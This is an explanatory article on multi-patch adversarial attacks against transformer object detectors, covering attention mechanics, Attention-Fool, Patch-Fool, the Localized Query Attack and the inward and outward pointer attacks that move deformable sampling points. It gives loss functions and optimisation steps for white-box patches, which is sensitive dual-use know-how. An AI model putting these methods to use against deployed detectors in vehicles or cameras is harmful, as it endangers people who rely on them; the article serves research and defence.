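# Multi-patch adversarial attacks that redirect attention in object detectors

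## How transformer detectors use attention, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision model fail. Its targets include object detectors, which find and name the things in a picture. The simplest attack uses a single patch, while multi-patch attacks divide the task between patches. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design in which a source patch redirects the detector's attention to a target patch, which contains the pattern that causes the error.

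These attacks work only because some detectors read from just a few places in an image. Those detectors are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention, and they read this way because they use a variant called deformable attention.

### Boxes, confidence and average precision

For every object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box, a class label such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Evaluators judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

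The standard detection score, average precision (AP), builds on this. *Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019) describes the version used with COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes. For one class and one IoU threshold, the evaluation goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident. It matches each box to a true object of the same class if their IoU reaches the threshold and no earlier box has matched that object. An unmatched box is a false positive. After each box, the evaluation updates precision, the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the fraction of true objects found so far. AP is the mean precision over 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), where the precision at each level is the highest the detector reaches at that recall or above. COCO then averages over the 80 classes and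 over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Some authors call this final average AP and others call it mAP, and most multiply it by 100.

If a test set contains two dogs and the detector boxes one perfectly but misses the other, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5. The detector never reaches a higher recall, so precision counts as 0 beyond that point. Of the 101 recall levels, 51 are at or below 0.5, which gives an AP of 51/101, or about 0.505. If the shifted box replaces the perfect one, it passes the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and fails the other six, so AP drops to 0.20. If the detector keeps the perfect box but adds a false one around empty grass with higher confidence, precision at the detected dog is 0.5 and AP falls to 0.25. A false box with lower confidence doesn't change AP.

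So a fall in AP under attack is not enough to tell whether the detector missed objects or misplaced their boxes. Pato and colleagues also point out that AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. An attack that halved every confidence would not change AP, but a system that discards boxes with confidence below 0.5 would lose every detection.

### Patches, bounded noise and the attacker's knowledge

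Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) started this line of work in *Adversarial Patch* with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. They optimised a patch that an attacker can print and place in almost any scene to make the classifier report a label of the attacker's choice and ignore everything else in view. *DPatch* (2018) extended the idea to detectors.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversarial patch as one that overwrites a small region of the image at a given location, using any colour values the image format allows. The patch's area is limited, but it does not have to be hard to see.

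The older kind of attack may change every pixel of the image, but each only slightly, so that a person doesn't notice. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical budget of 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In an image of 768 by 768 pixels, this attack can change all 589,824 pixels. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels covers only 2,304 of them, or 0.4%, but can turn any of those from black to white.

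Bounded noise is very effective against current detectors. Jayasundara and colleagues used it to cut the mAP of one standard transformer detector on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97, and that of a much stronger one from 56.8 to 1.44. But it is hard to use in practice, because an attacker who changes every pixel by a precise small amount needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. *DPatch* gives this as a reason to use patches against webcams and autonomous vehicles. A patch can be put on a wall or a shirt, but it covers only a small area, and its effect has to spread from there to objects elsewhere in the picture.

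Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this as one way to classify them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how much changing each pixel of the patch would raise or lower some measure of error. Optimising the patch is then straightforward. The attacker starts from random pixels, computes the gradient, nudges every pixel in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in images and see the outputs, which makes finding a patch harder but still possible. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers, lists the patches of Brown and colleagues as white-box and cites a later attack, PatchAttack, that finds its patches by reinforcement learning without access to the model's internals.

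Alam and colleagues assume white-box access throughout, including access to the part of the network that determines where attention is directed. They mention that an attacker might be able to use a substitute model, but don't explore this. Their results therefore describe what an attacker with a copy of the detector can do. This assumption is realistic for detectors whose weights anyone can download, but much less so for a company's private model.

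### From image to boxes in DETR

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) introduced DETR, the "detection transformer" that the later models build on. DETR processes an image in four stages.

The first is the backbone, a convolutional network that shrinks the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. The grid has 1/32 of the image's height and width, so an 800 by 800 pixel image becomes a 25 by 25 grid. Each of the 625 vectors is a token that represents one 32 by 32 pixel cell of the image. DETR arranges the tokens in a sequence and adds an encoding of position to each, because attention alone does not account for order.

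The tokens then pass through the encoder, a stack of layers in which they exchange information through self-attention. In each layer, every token acts both as a query, which gathers information, and as a key, from which other tokens may gather it. This lets a token on a dog's head gather information from a token on its tail, even if they are half the image apart.

The decoder starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, typically 100 of them. In each decoder layer, the object queries first attend to one another, which helps prevent two of them from detecting the same object. They then gather information from the encoder's image tokens through cross-attention, with the object queries as the queries and the image tokens as the keys.

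At the end, a small network turns each object query into one box and one label. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, so most of the 100 queries match no object, and DETR has a "no object" label for them. In training, a matching algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, and DETR learns to label the rest "no object". DETR doesn't need the extra step that earlier detectors used to delete duplicate boxes.

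A patch of 48 by 48 pixels overlaps at most nine of the 625 cells. The backbone's convolutions spread its influence somewhat further, since each feature vector takes in pixels from beyond its own cell. Most tokens are still nearly unaffected at first, but attention can carry the disturbance across the image. Every object query uses the encoder's output, so, as Jayasundara and colleagues argue, corrupting that output also disrupts the decoder, however good the backbone is.

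### Dense attention

DETR uses dense attention, in which every query compares itself with every key. Write $z_q$ for the feature vector of query $q$ and $x_k$ for that of key $k$, and let there be $K$ keys. An attention layer has $H$ heads, which are copies of the operation that work in parallel and can learn to look for different things. In symbols close to those of Alam and colleagues, head $h$ gathers for query $q$

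$$g_{hq} = W'_h \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{hqk}\, x_k, \qquad A_{hqk} = \frac{e^{s_{hqk}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{hqj}}}, \qquad s_{hqk} = \frac{(U_h z_q)\cdot(U'_h x_k)}{\sqrt{C_h}}.$$

The first sum is a weighted average over all keys. The attention weight $A_{hqk}$ is the share that key $k$ contributes to the average for query $q$, and the weights for each query add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each head's result by that head's own matrix $W_h$ and adds up the products. The matrices $W_h$, $W'_h$, $U_h$ and $U'_h$ are learned, and $C_h$ is the length of the vectors inside one head.

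The weight comes from a dot product, which measures how well the query and the key match after the matrices have transformed them. The exponential and the division that makes the weights sum to 1 form the softmax function, which exaggerates differences between the scaled dot products. With three keys whose scaled dot products are 2, 0 and 0, the first key gets 79% of the weight and the others get 11% each. The key's content therefore affects how much attention it receives, so an attacker who controls a key through a patch can try to draw attention to the patch.

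Dense attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of tokens. With 625 tokens, each encoder head computes 625 × 625 = 390,625 query-key pairs in every layer. Small objects need a finer grid, but halving the cell size would quadruple the number of tokens and multiply the pairs by sixteen. Dense attention is also slow to train. Before training, every key gets about the same weight, here roughly 1/625, and the network has to learn to concentrate on a few useful places. DETR needed 500 passes over the COCO training images.

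### Deformable attention

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced the comparison with a prediction. In deformable attention each query reads from only a few locations, called sampling points, and it computes those locations from its own feature vector:

$$g_{hq} = W'_h \sum_{k=1}^{R} A_{hqk}\, x(\ell_{hqk}), \qquad \ell_{hqk} = p_q + \Delta p_{hqk}.$$

The layer combines the heads as before. Here $p_q$ is the query's reference point, a position in the image. In the encoder, it is the token's own location. In the decoder, the model predicts it from the object query as a first guess at the centre of the box. $\Delta p_{hqk}$ is a horizontal and vertical offset from the reference point, and $x(\ell_{hqk})$ is the feature vector at the resulting sampling point, $\ell_{hqk}$. The sampling point usually falls between grid cells, so the model blends the feature vectors of the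 four nearest cells. $R$, the number of sampling points per head, is far smaller than $K$.

Both the offsets and the attention weights are linear functions of the query's feature vector, with a softmax applied to the weights so that they sum to 1. The model therefore determines where to sample and how much each sample counts without comparing the query with the features at the sampling points.

Deformable DETR uses four feature maps of different resolutions so that it can find both large and small objects. Each attention head samples four points on each map, or 16 in total. With eight heads, one query has 128 sampling points, and the model computes their 256 offset coordinates and 128 weights from a single vector.

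If 625 queries use 16 sampling points each, a head makes 10,000 reads, whereas dense attention computes 390,625 pairs. The gap widens with resolution. For an image of 800 by 800 pixels, the four maps hold about 13,300 tokens in total. Dense attention would compute about 177 million pairs per head, while deformable attention makes about 213,000 reads. The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in operations, partly because computer memory handles scattered reads inefficiently. Zhu and colleagues measured 19 images per second with deformable attention, compared with 12 for a higher-resolution version of DETR.

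Deformable DETR reached 43.8 AP on COCO after 50 passes over the training images, while the original DETR reached 42.0 after 500. On small objects, Deformable DETR scored 26.4 and the original scored 20.5. Two refinements raised Deformable DETR's overall score to 46.2. One corrects the boxes layer by layer, and the other takes the decoder's starting boxes from the encoder's output.

Deformable attention replaced dense attention wherever the model attends to image features. The object queries in the decoder still attend to one another through dense attention, since there are only a few hundred of them and the computation is manageable.

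### Detectors that use it today

The best-known descendant is DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which keeps deformable attention but improves the training and the choice of starting boxes. It set a record of 63.3 AP on COCO's test set and was the first detector of this type to lead the public ranking. DINOv2, despite the name, is an unrelated image encoder. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked two models with bounded noise, the stronger of which was a DINO detector.

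Deformable attention is still in use. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in the encoders and decoders of modern DETR-like models, and *Fear of Memorizing Objects* (2026), which presents a detector for objects known only from a 3D model, reuses the whole Deformable DETR transformer. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO, and its decoder also uses deformable attention. Its backbone is a vision transformer that uses ordinary attention. Judging only from the architecture, an attack on sampling points might therefore have fewer layers to target than in DINO.

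Other members of the family differ more. Conditional DETR keeps the dense self-attention of the original, according to *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026). Many detectors in use are not transformers of this kind. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) say that the YOLO family, which relies on standard convolutions, remains the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that develops YOLO26, but their explanation is plausible: convolutions run on almost any chip, while deformable attention often needs custom code. An attack that moves deformable attention's sampling points would not work on a purely convolutional detector, because it has no such points.

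In dense attention, every query reads from every location, and the image influences how much weight each location gets. In deformable attention, the image also influences which locations each query reads, so someone who alters the image can change those locations. The sampling offsets depend on the query's feature vector, which the backbone and earlier layers have computed from the pixels. Zhu and colleagues put no limit on the size of the offsets, so a sampling point can in principle land anywhere. The one exception is the first decoder layer of the basic model, where the object queries do not yet contain any information from the image and the sampling points are the same for every image.

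## Single patches that draw attention to themselves

The first attacks on attention targeted models that use dense attention, where one patch is enough. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, makes the token under the patch match almost every query so well that the queries gather most of their information from it and little from the objects in the picture. Later attacks, including the collaborative one, also put attention into the loss.

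### Why ordinary gradients barely change attention weights

An ordinary patch attack works on the model's output. The attacker picks a loss such as cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted labels are from given ones, and follows its gradient back to the pixels of the patch. The gradient passes through every attention layer on the way, and each layer offers it two routes. Take one head and write $v_k = W'_h x_k$ for the vector that key $k$ contributes, which is called its value. A small change in the patch changes what query $q$ gathers by

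$$\delta g_{hq} = \sum_{k} A_{hqk}\,\delta v_k \;+\; \sum_{k} \delta A_{hqk}\, v_k .$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two on a natural image, in the first six layers of several vision transformers, which are classifiers that cut an image into square tiles and turn each tile into a token. The median gradient through the weights was between 15 and 37 times smaller than the gradient through the values, and they give about 20 as the typical factor. An attack that follows the combined gradient therefore mostly changes what the patch's token contributes and does little to increase the attention that token gets.

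The softmax causes this because the slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is close to zero whenever the weight is close to 0 or 1. If 625 keys have equal scores, each gets 0.16% of a query's attention. Raising one key's score by 1 increases its share to only 0.43%, but raising it by 5 increases the share to 19%, and raising it by 10 increases it to 97%. The slope is 0.0016 at the start, 0.155 after a rise of 5, and 0.027 after a rise of 10. An attacker who starts from a clean image is on the flat part of this curve, where the gradient gives little indication that a larger increase in the score would draw most of the query's attention.

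The curve is also flat at the top. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), a paper on training transformers, derives that once one key has nearly all the weight, the gradient vanishes for every token. So if a query already concentrates on a dog's head, an ordinary attack has trouble redirecting it.

DETR fits this account less well than the classifiers do. The gradient through the weights was 14 to 29 times smaller in the inner layers of its encoder, but only about 9 times smaller in the last layer and 5 times smaller in the first. Ordinary losses can also disturb DETR's attention if the attacker controls enough pixels. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) compares self-attention maps from DETR's last encoder layer before and after two standard whole-image noise attacks. The highlighted object regions shrink noticeably under both. The small gradient still makes attention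 an inefficient target for an ordinary attack, especially one confined to a small patch.

### A loss on the scores themselves

Attention-Fool gets around the softmax by working on the scores that go into it. The attacker picks the key $i^*$ whose token lies under the patch and maximises its average score over all $Q$ queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{h} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_{hqi^*}.$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to each score is $1/Q$ whatever the current attention weight, so it is the same when the key has 0.16% of the attention as when it has 19%. Optimizing this loss moves one key's vector towards the vectors of all the queries at once.

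A transformer has many heads in many layers, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which of them are vulnerable. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore combine the losses from all heads using a smooth version of the maximum, $\log \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e^{\mathcal{L}_{lh}}$, where $l$ counts the layers. A plain average would reward a small change in every head, which might capture none of them. If two heads have average scores of 3 and 0, the smooth maximum gives the first head 95% of the gradient, while a plain average would split it equally. The attack also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, because a head with long vectors would otherwise dominate the sum. The attacker can add the result to the ordinary loss, so that one patch both attracts attention and pushes the output towards an error.

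The first tests were on classifiers, with 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner replaced exactly one tile, or 0.5% of the image. With the ordinary loss, the patch cut the accuracy of a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, from 85.0% to 13.5%. Adding the attention loss cut it to 5.0%. With a stronger optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next, adding the attention loss lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 3.1% to 0.1%, but slightly raised the accuracy of another classifier, DeiT-B, from 16.8% to 19.3%.

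### When one key can win every query

Moving a key towards one query may move it away from another, so a single key may not be able to attract most of the attention from every query. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when it can, using a small artificial attention layer. Its tokens were random vectors whose coordinates had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The layer multiplied each token by $-w$ to make a query and by $+w$ to make a key. The attacker could change one token, by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, and succeeded if that token received at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries.

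Three conditions reduced the change that the attacker needed: larger weights $w$, longer vectors, and a mean $\mu$ further from zero. A short calculation shows why. If the attacker lowers every coordinate of the token by $\varepsilon$, its score rises on average by

$$w^2\,\mu\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. With $w=1$, $\mu=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $d=64$, the average rise is 16. With vectors of length 16, it is 8. If $\mu$ is zero, the average rise is also zero, because the queries point in all directions and the key gets closer to some only by getting further from others. When the mean is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another, so a key that moves towards the query cluster becomes a better match for nearly all of them.

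Trained models tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long by design. The normalisation step before attention usually adds a learned offset, so the tokens are not centred on zero. Training also makes the query and key matrices amplify vectors much more strongly. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this by the largest singular value of the matrices' product, which is the most it can stretch any vector. In DETR's encoder, this value was about 1.3 before training and between 8 and 50 afterwards, depending on the layer. The measurements support their use of the artificial layer as an analogy for trained models, but don't prove that one key can dominate attention for every query in a real picture, where a dog and the grass behind it may produce different queries.

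### The test on DETR

The DETR experiment used 100 images from COCO's validation set and a patch centred on pixel (80, 80), near the top left corner. In the standard models, this is the centre of one 32 by 32 pixel cell, and the attack targeted that cell's token as the key. The ordinary loss pushed predictions towards "no object" to make the detector miss objects.

Lovisotto and colleagues restricted the attention loss to the first encoder layer, because they suspected that the large activations from the convolutional backbone made this layer fragile. They also replaced the smooth maximum over the heads with an ordinary one. They optimised each patch for 1,000 steps.

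They also took care over the scoring. An object underneath the patch might disappear simply because the patch hides it, and a patch might attract false boxes around itself. They therefore ignored every predicted or true box with more than half of its area inside the patch. The remaining change in mAP mostly concerns objects elsewhere in the picture. These are the results for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which covers less than 0.64% of the image:

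| Model | No patch | Ordinary loss | Ordinary and attention loss | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DETR-DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DETR-DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

R50 and R101 are backbones with 50 and 101 layers, and DC5 marks models whose token grid has twice the resolution. Adding the attention loss made the patch stronger on all four models, but by very different amounts. It removed almost all of the mAP that DETR-R101 had kept under the ordinary loss, while DETR-R50 still had 21.03 mAP. With a smaller 48-by-48-pixel patch, the ordinary loss alone reduced DETR-R101 to 37.89 mAP and DETR-R50 to 42.08, and both losses together reduced them to 9.80 and 34.88.

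The last column gives the most direct evidence about attention, because those patches were optimized only to attract queries in one layer, without using the detector's output. At this patch size, they did more damage on every model than patches optimized with the ordinary loss. At 48 by 48 pixels, they still did more damage on the two larger backbones, but not on the two smaller ones.

A further check traced the damage to the targeted token. The backbone spreads a patch's influence across several neighbouring tokens, so any of them could have been responsible. Restoring the clean version of the targeted token, while leaving the rest of the patched image unchanged, raised DETR-R101's score from 2.07 to 48.85 mAP. With the ordinary patch, the same swap raised the score only from 31.76 to 33.35.

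The sample is small, and DETR-R50's clean score of 53.00 is well above the roughly 42 it reaches on the full validation set, so these numbers are not directly comparable with other COCO results. The weak-gradient explanation also has a gap. The attack targeted DETR's first encoder layer, where the gradient through the attention weights is only about 5 times smaller than the one through the values. If the weak gradient were the only reason the attention loss helped, the loss should have helped least in that layer. The experimenters also suspected that this layer is fragile, which may matter more, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

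### Patch-Fool and losses after the softmax

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar attack, *Patch-Fool*, at about the same time. Their loss sums the attention weights that the patch receives in each layer, $\sum_h \sum_q A_{hqi^*}$. It has the same aim as Attention-Fool's loss but uses the weights after the softmax, so it has the softmax's small gradient. In the example with 625 equal keys, its slope at the starting point is 0.0016, compared with 1 for a loss on the pre-softmax score.

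Patch-Fool also chooses where to put the patch, replacing the tile that receives the most total attention in the fifth layer on the clean image. Fu and colleagues tested the attack only on classifiers, using 2,500 ImageNet images.

They found that their two losses could work against each other. With one patched tile and the ordinary loss alone, DeiT-B kept 22.12% accuracy. Simply adding the attention loss made the attack much weaker, and accuracy rose to 63.46%. They fixed this with PCGrad, which removes any part of one gradient that points against the other. Accuracy then fell to 18.95%, about three points below the result without the attention loss. Alam and colleagues later used PCGrad for the same purpose.

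Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two attention losses under the same optimiser, with the patch in the same corner. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy under Patch-Fool's loss and 0.1% under theirs. This compares only the losses, not the complete attacks, because they left out Patch-Fool's choice of location and replaced its optimiser. Jayasundara and colleagues later found a similar effect in a detector, DETR. They ran their whole-image noise attack with the objective defined either before the softmax, on attention scores, or after it, on attention weights, and changed nothing else. When the goal was to spread attention evenly, DETR kept 0.97 mAP with the objective before the softmax and 7.96 with it after. When the goal was to reverse the ranking of the keys, it kept 1.28 and 7.45 mAP respectively. Their attack has no patch and doesn't favour a particular key, but it tests the same choice between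 scores and weights.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) later used a loss of this kind outside image recognition, to attack models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The loss rewards increases in the patch's share of the attention from words relevant to the robot's action, and penalises increases elsewhere in the image.

### The Localized Query Attack

In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether a patch should be designed to attract every query. They argue that a single patch is hard to match to both object and background tokens because their features are very different. They also observed that a patch trained to attract attention from everywhere mainly affected its own surroundings. This seems to conflict with the success of Attention-Fool, but Attention-Fool optimises a patch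 for a given image. Wang and colleagues wanted a patch that works on many images and on detectors it was not trained on, and the variety among queries is a bigger obstacle to that.

Their Localized Query Attack (LQA) therefore puts the patch on the object. During training, the patch appears at a random position inside a detected box, and the encoder loss adds up the attention scores between the patch's tokens and the other tokens in that box:

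$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{En}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} a\big(x^{\text{adv}}_j,\, x^{\text{obj}}_i\big).$$

Here $x^{\text{adv}}_j$ is a token under the patch, $x^{\text{obj}}_i$ is a token of the object, and $a$ is the attention score. The attack tries to increase this sum. As written, the formula makes the patch token the query and the object token the key, the reverse of Attention-Fool, although the stated aim is to redirect the model's focus to the patch. By the paper's measure, attention on object tokens rose 4.8 times as much as attention on background tokens, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool.

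LQA also attacks cross-attention in the decoder. Each cross-attention step gathers information from the encoder's tokens, and the decoder then adds the original query back to the result. This addition, called a residual connection, protects the query because a corrupted encoder token affects only the gathered information. Wang and colleagues found that outputs resembled the residual more closely in later decoder layers, so the patch's influence faded. They split each output into one share for every encoder token and one for the residual, and trained the patch to reduce the residual's share. This gives the encoder's tokens more influence, including the clean ones as well as the patch's.

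Two further terms in the loss push predictions towards the background class and keep the patch smooth enough to work when printed or displayed. LQA lowered precision by an average of 38.41 points over five detectors it was not trained on when the terms had equal weights, and by 57.67 points when the weights changed during training according to how quickly each loss was falling.

The patch was trained on the original DETR, using the INRIA Person dataset of pedestrian photographs. In the tests, it sat at the centre of each person, and its width was 0.13 times the height of the person's bounding box. The five target detectors were Anchor-DETR, DAB-DETR, Conditional-DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO, the last two of which use deformable attention. All scores are drops in average precision for the person class at an IoU threshold of 0.50, a more lenient measure than COCO's usual average over ten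 thresholds.

On the INRIA test images, LQA's drop averaged 57.67 points, compared with 39.29 for the next best method and 35.76 for Patch-Fool. Of LQA's two losses aimed at attention, the encoder loss contributed far more. Adding it to a plain adversarial patch raised the average drop from about 30 points to about 51, while adding the decoder loss alone raised it to 34. On photographs of people from COCO, LQA's five drops average 39.22 points, compared with 28.85 for the next best method. (The paper gives LQA's average as 33.82, which does not match its individual scores.) The comparison did not include Attention-Fool, so the results don't show how LQA compares with a global loss on the scores before the softmax.

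The patch transferred unevenly to the deformable detectors. On the INRIA images, precision fell by 56.62 points for Deformable DETR and by 38.45 for DINO, the smallest drop of the five. These drops do not show that the patch captured the detectors' attention, because it sat on the object to be detected, where it could damage local features whatever kind of attention followed. A plain adversarial patch in the same position, with no attention loss, lowered Deformable DETR's precision by 36.48 points. The attention losses added about 20 points to that drop, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where the sampling points went.

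In the physical test, the experimenters displayed the patch on a tablet screen, filmed the scene with a phone, and ran Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video, counting detections with a confidence above 0.7. Their example frames show that the attack can work through a camera, but they give no success rate. They report that lighting, viewing angle and the material used to display the patch all affected the attack significantly.

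### Why these attacks fail on deformable attention

A patch in a corner needs attention to carry its influence to distant objects. Alam and colleagues give two reasons why an attack designed for dense attention cannot achieve this in a deformable detector.

In Deformable DETR, no key is visible to all queries. In dense attention, every key gets at least a little weight from every query, so a key with a high enough score will always dominate. A Deformable DETR query has 128 sampling points in each layer, and each point blends the features of four cells, so the query can read at most 512 of the roughly 13,300 tokens in an 800 by 800 pixel image, or less than 4%. Many queries don't read even the most widely read token, and an attacker can't raise a token's attention weight for a query that doesn't read it.

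The other reason is that the selection changes with the image, so there is no fixed pattern for a patch to exploit. Many queries may attend to a location in one photograph, but few may do so in the next. The later conference version of the paper, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025), gives this dependence on the data as the main reason earlier attacks don't transfer. Its supplement combines the two points, stating that there is no single set of key tokens on which all queries focus at once.

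The formula for deformable attention suggests a more basic obstacle to Attention-Fool, which raises the dot product between a query and a key. Deformable attention computes its weights from the query's features alone, without this dot product, so making the token under the patch resemble the queries has no direct effect on how much attention it gets. Lovisotto and colleagues had expected other kinds of attention to be less affected by the weakness they found.

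Alam and colleagues also tested the claim with a baseline based mainly on Attention-Fool and partly on Patch-Fool. The baseline did little damage to Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. It may not have been the strongest available, because the loss they give for these earlier attacks averages the attention weights after the softmax, as in Patch-Fool but not Attention-Fool. But the structural argument holds for either loss, since neither can give weight to a token that the query never samples.

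Both reasons assume that the attacker does not move the sampling points. But the image's pixels influence where those points fall, so an attacker with the model's weights can optimize a patch with a loss that favors moving them. Even a single patch can draw the points to itself, as in the standalone patch attack that Alam and colleagues built alongside the collaborative one.

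## How a source patch redirects deformable attention

In the collaborative attack, the source patch serves only to move the detector's sampling points, which Alam and colleagues call "pointers", to a place the attacker chooses. They also tested this step on its own, in two attacks that have no pattern aimed at the detection loss. The inward pointer attack (IP) moves sampling points towards chosen locations, and the outward pointer attack (OP) moves them away. The attacker needs the model's weights and a set of images, but not the images' correct labels or the detector's training loss. Both attacks can seriously impair detection if the patches are large enough.

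### Choosing the locations and masking the patch

The attacker first chooses a source location for the patch and a target location for the sampling points. In an example from the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, the source patch is at pixel (400, 400) and the target is at (100, 100), about 424 pixels away. An attacker can use several sources and several targets, up to the number of sampling points per head.

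A mask keeps the changes inside the patch. The mask $M$ is a grid with the height and width of the image. It holds a 1 at every pixel inside a square of side $a$ at the source location and a 0 everywhere else. A second array, the perturbation frame $E$, holds a colour change for every pixel. The patched image is

$$X' = X + E \otimes M,$$

where $X$ is the original image and $\otimes$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 768 by 768, the mask contains 1,024 ones among 589,824 entries. The zeros cancel the rest of $E$, so the gradient there is zero and the optimiser changes only the pixels of the patch.

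Unlike an Attention-Fool patch, this patch has to work on many images, because the attacker adds the same $E$ to every training image. As written, the formula adds the patch to the pixels underneath instead of covering them as a printed patch would, so the same $E$ would look different over grass than over a road.

In each training step, the attacker runs the detector on the patched images and measures how far the sampling points in every layer lie from the target. The gradient of that distance shows how to change the source patch's pixels to bring the points closer.

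### The inward pointer loss

The distance measure is the inward pointer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{DQR}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\big\lVert\, p_q+\Delta p_{lhqdk}-T_k \,\big\rVert^2 .$$

The indices pick out one sampling point: layer $l$, head $h$, query $q$, feature map $d$, and point $k$ on that map. The capital letters $L$, $H$, $Q$ and $D$ are the numbers of layers, heads, queries and maps, and $R$ here counts the points on a single map. In Deformable DETR, $H$ is 8, and $D$ and $R$ are both 4. The reference point $p_q$ plus the offset $\Delta p_{lhqdk}$ gives the position of the sampling point, $T_k$ is the target for point $k$, and the bars with the exponent give the squared distance between them. With a single target, every $T_k$ is the same location. With two, the attacker repeats them until the list has $R$ entries, so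 that some points go to one target and some to the other. (The published formula divides by $DQK$ instead of $DQR$, but this only rescales the loss by a constant.)

For example, a query in the middle of the image has its reference point at (0.50, 0.50), in coordinates that run from 0 to 1. Its four sampling points lie 0.02 to the left, right, top and bottom. The target is (0.13, 0.13), which is about pixel (100, 100) in an image 768 pixels wide. The left point, at (0.48, 0.50), has a squared distance of $0.35^2 + 0.37^2 = 0.259$ from the target, as does the top point. The right and bottom points each have a squared distance of $0.39^2 + 0.37^2 = 0.289$, so the mean is 0.274. If each point moves halfway to the target, every distance halves and the mean squared distance falls to a quarter, or 0.069. The spread of the points around their centre contributes only 0.0004 of the initial 0.274, and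 the rest comes from the distance between that centre and the target.

The patch has to move many sampling points at once. A 768 by 768 pixel image gives four feature maps that are 96, 48, 24 and 12 cells wide, with 12,240 tokens in total. Each token has 128 sampling points, so each encoder layer has about 1.57 million. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 3,072 colour values that can be changed to move them.

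The inward pointer loss pulls every sampling point directly towards the target. The pull grows with distance, so the gradient at a distance of 0.5 is five times as large as at 0.1. The detector's ordinary loss alone would give an attacker little help, because its gradient for a sampling point's position depends only on the differences between the four cells blended at that point, and carries no information about a harmful pattern 400 pixels away. The offsets also don't pass through a softmax, so the flat regions that hinder attacks on dense attention don't arise.

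Points should still be harder to move on finer maps. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.ops.multi_scale_deform_attn*, an open implementation of deformable attention, the network computes each offset in cells and then divides it by the width or height of the map. To move a point left by 0.37 of the image, the horizontal offset must change by about 36 cells on the finest map but only 4.4 on the coarsest. Zhu and colleagues begin training with offsets of one to four cells and point each of the eight heads in a different direction. If the trained offsets are of similar size, the change needed on the coarsest map is modest, but the one needed on the finest is very unusual.

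In the version of Deformable DETR that refines its boxes layer by layer, the decoder scales each offset by the size of the current box. An offset of 4 moves a sampling point by half the box's width. If the box is one tenth as wide as the image, moving a point by 0.37 of the image's width takes an offset of about 30.

### The outward pointer attack

The outward pointer attack negates the inward loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, so reducing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ increases the mean squared distance between the sampling points and $T$.

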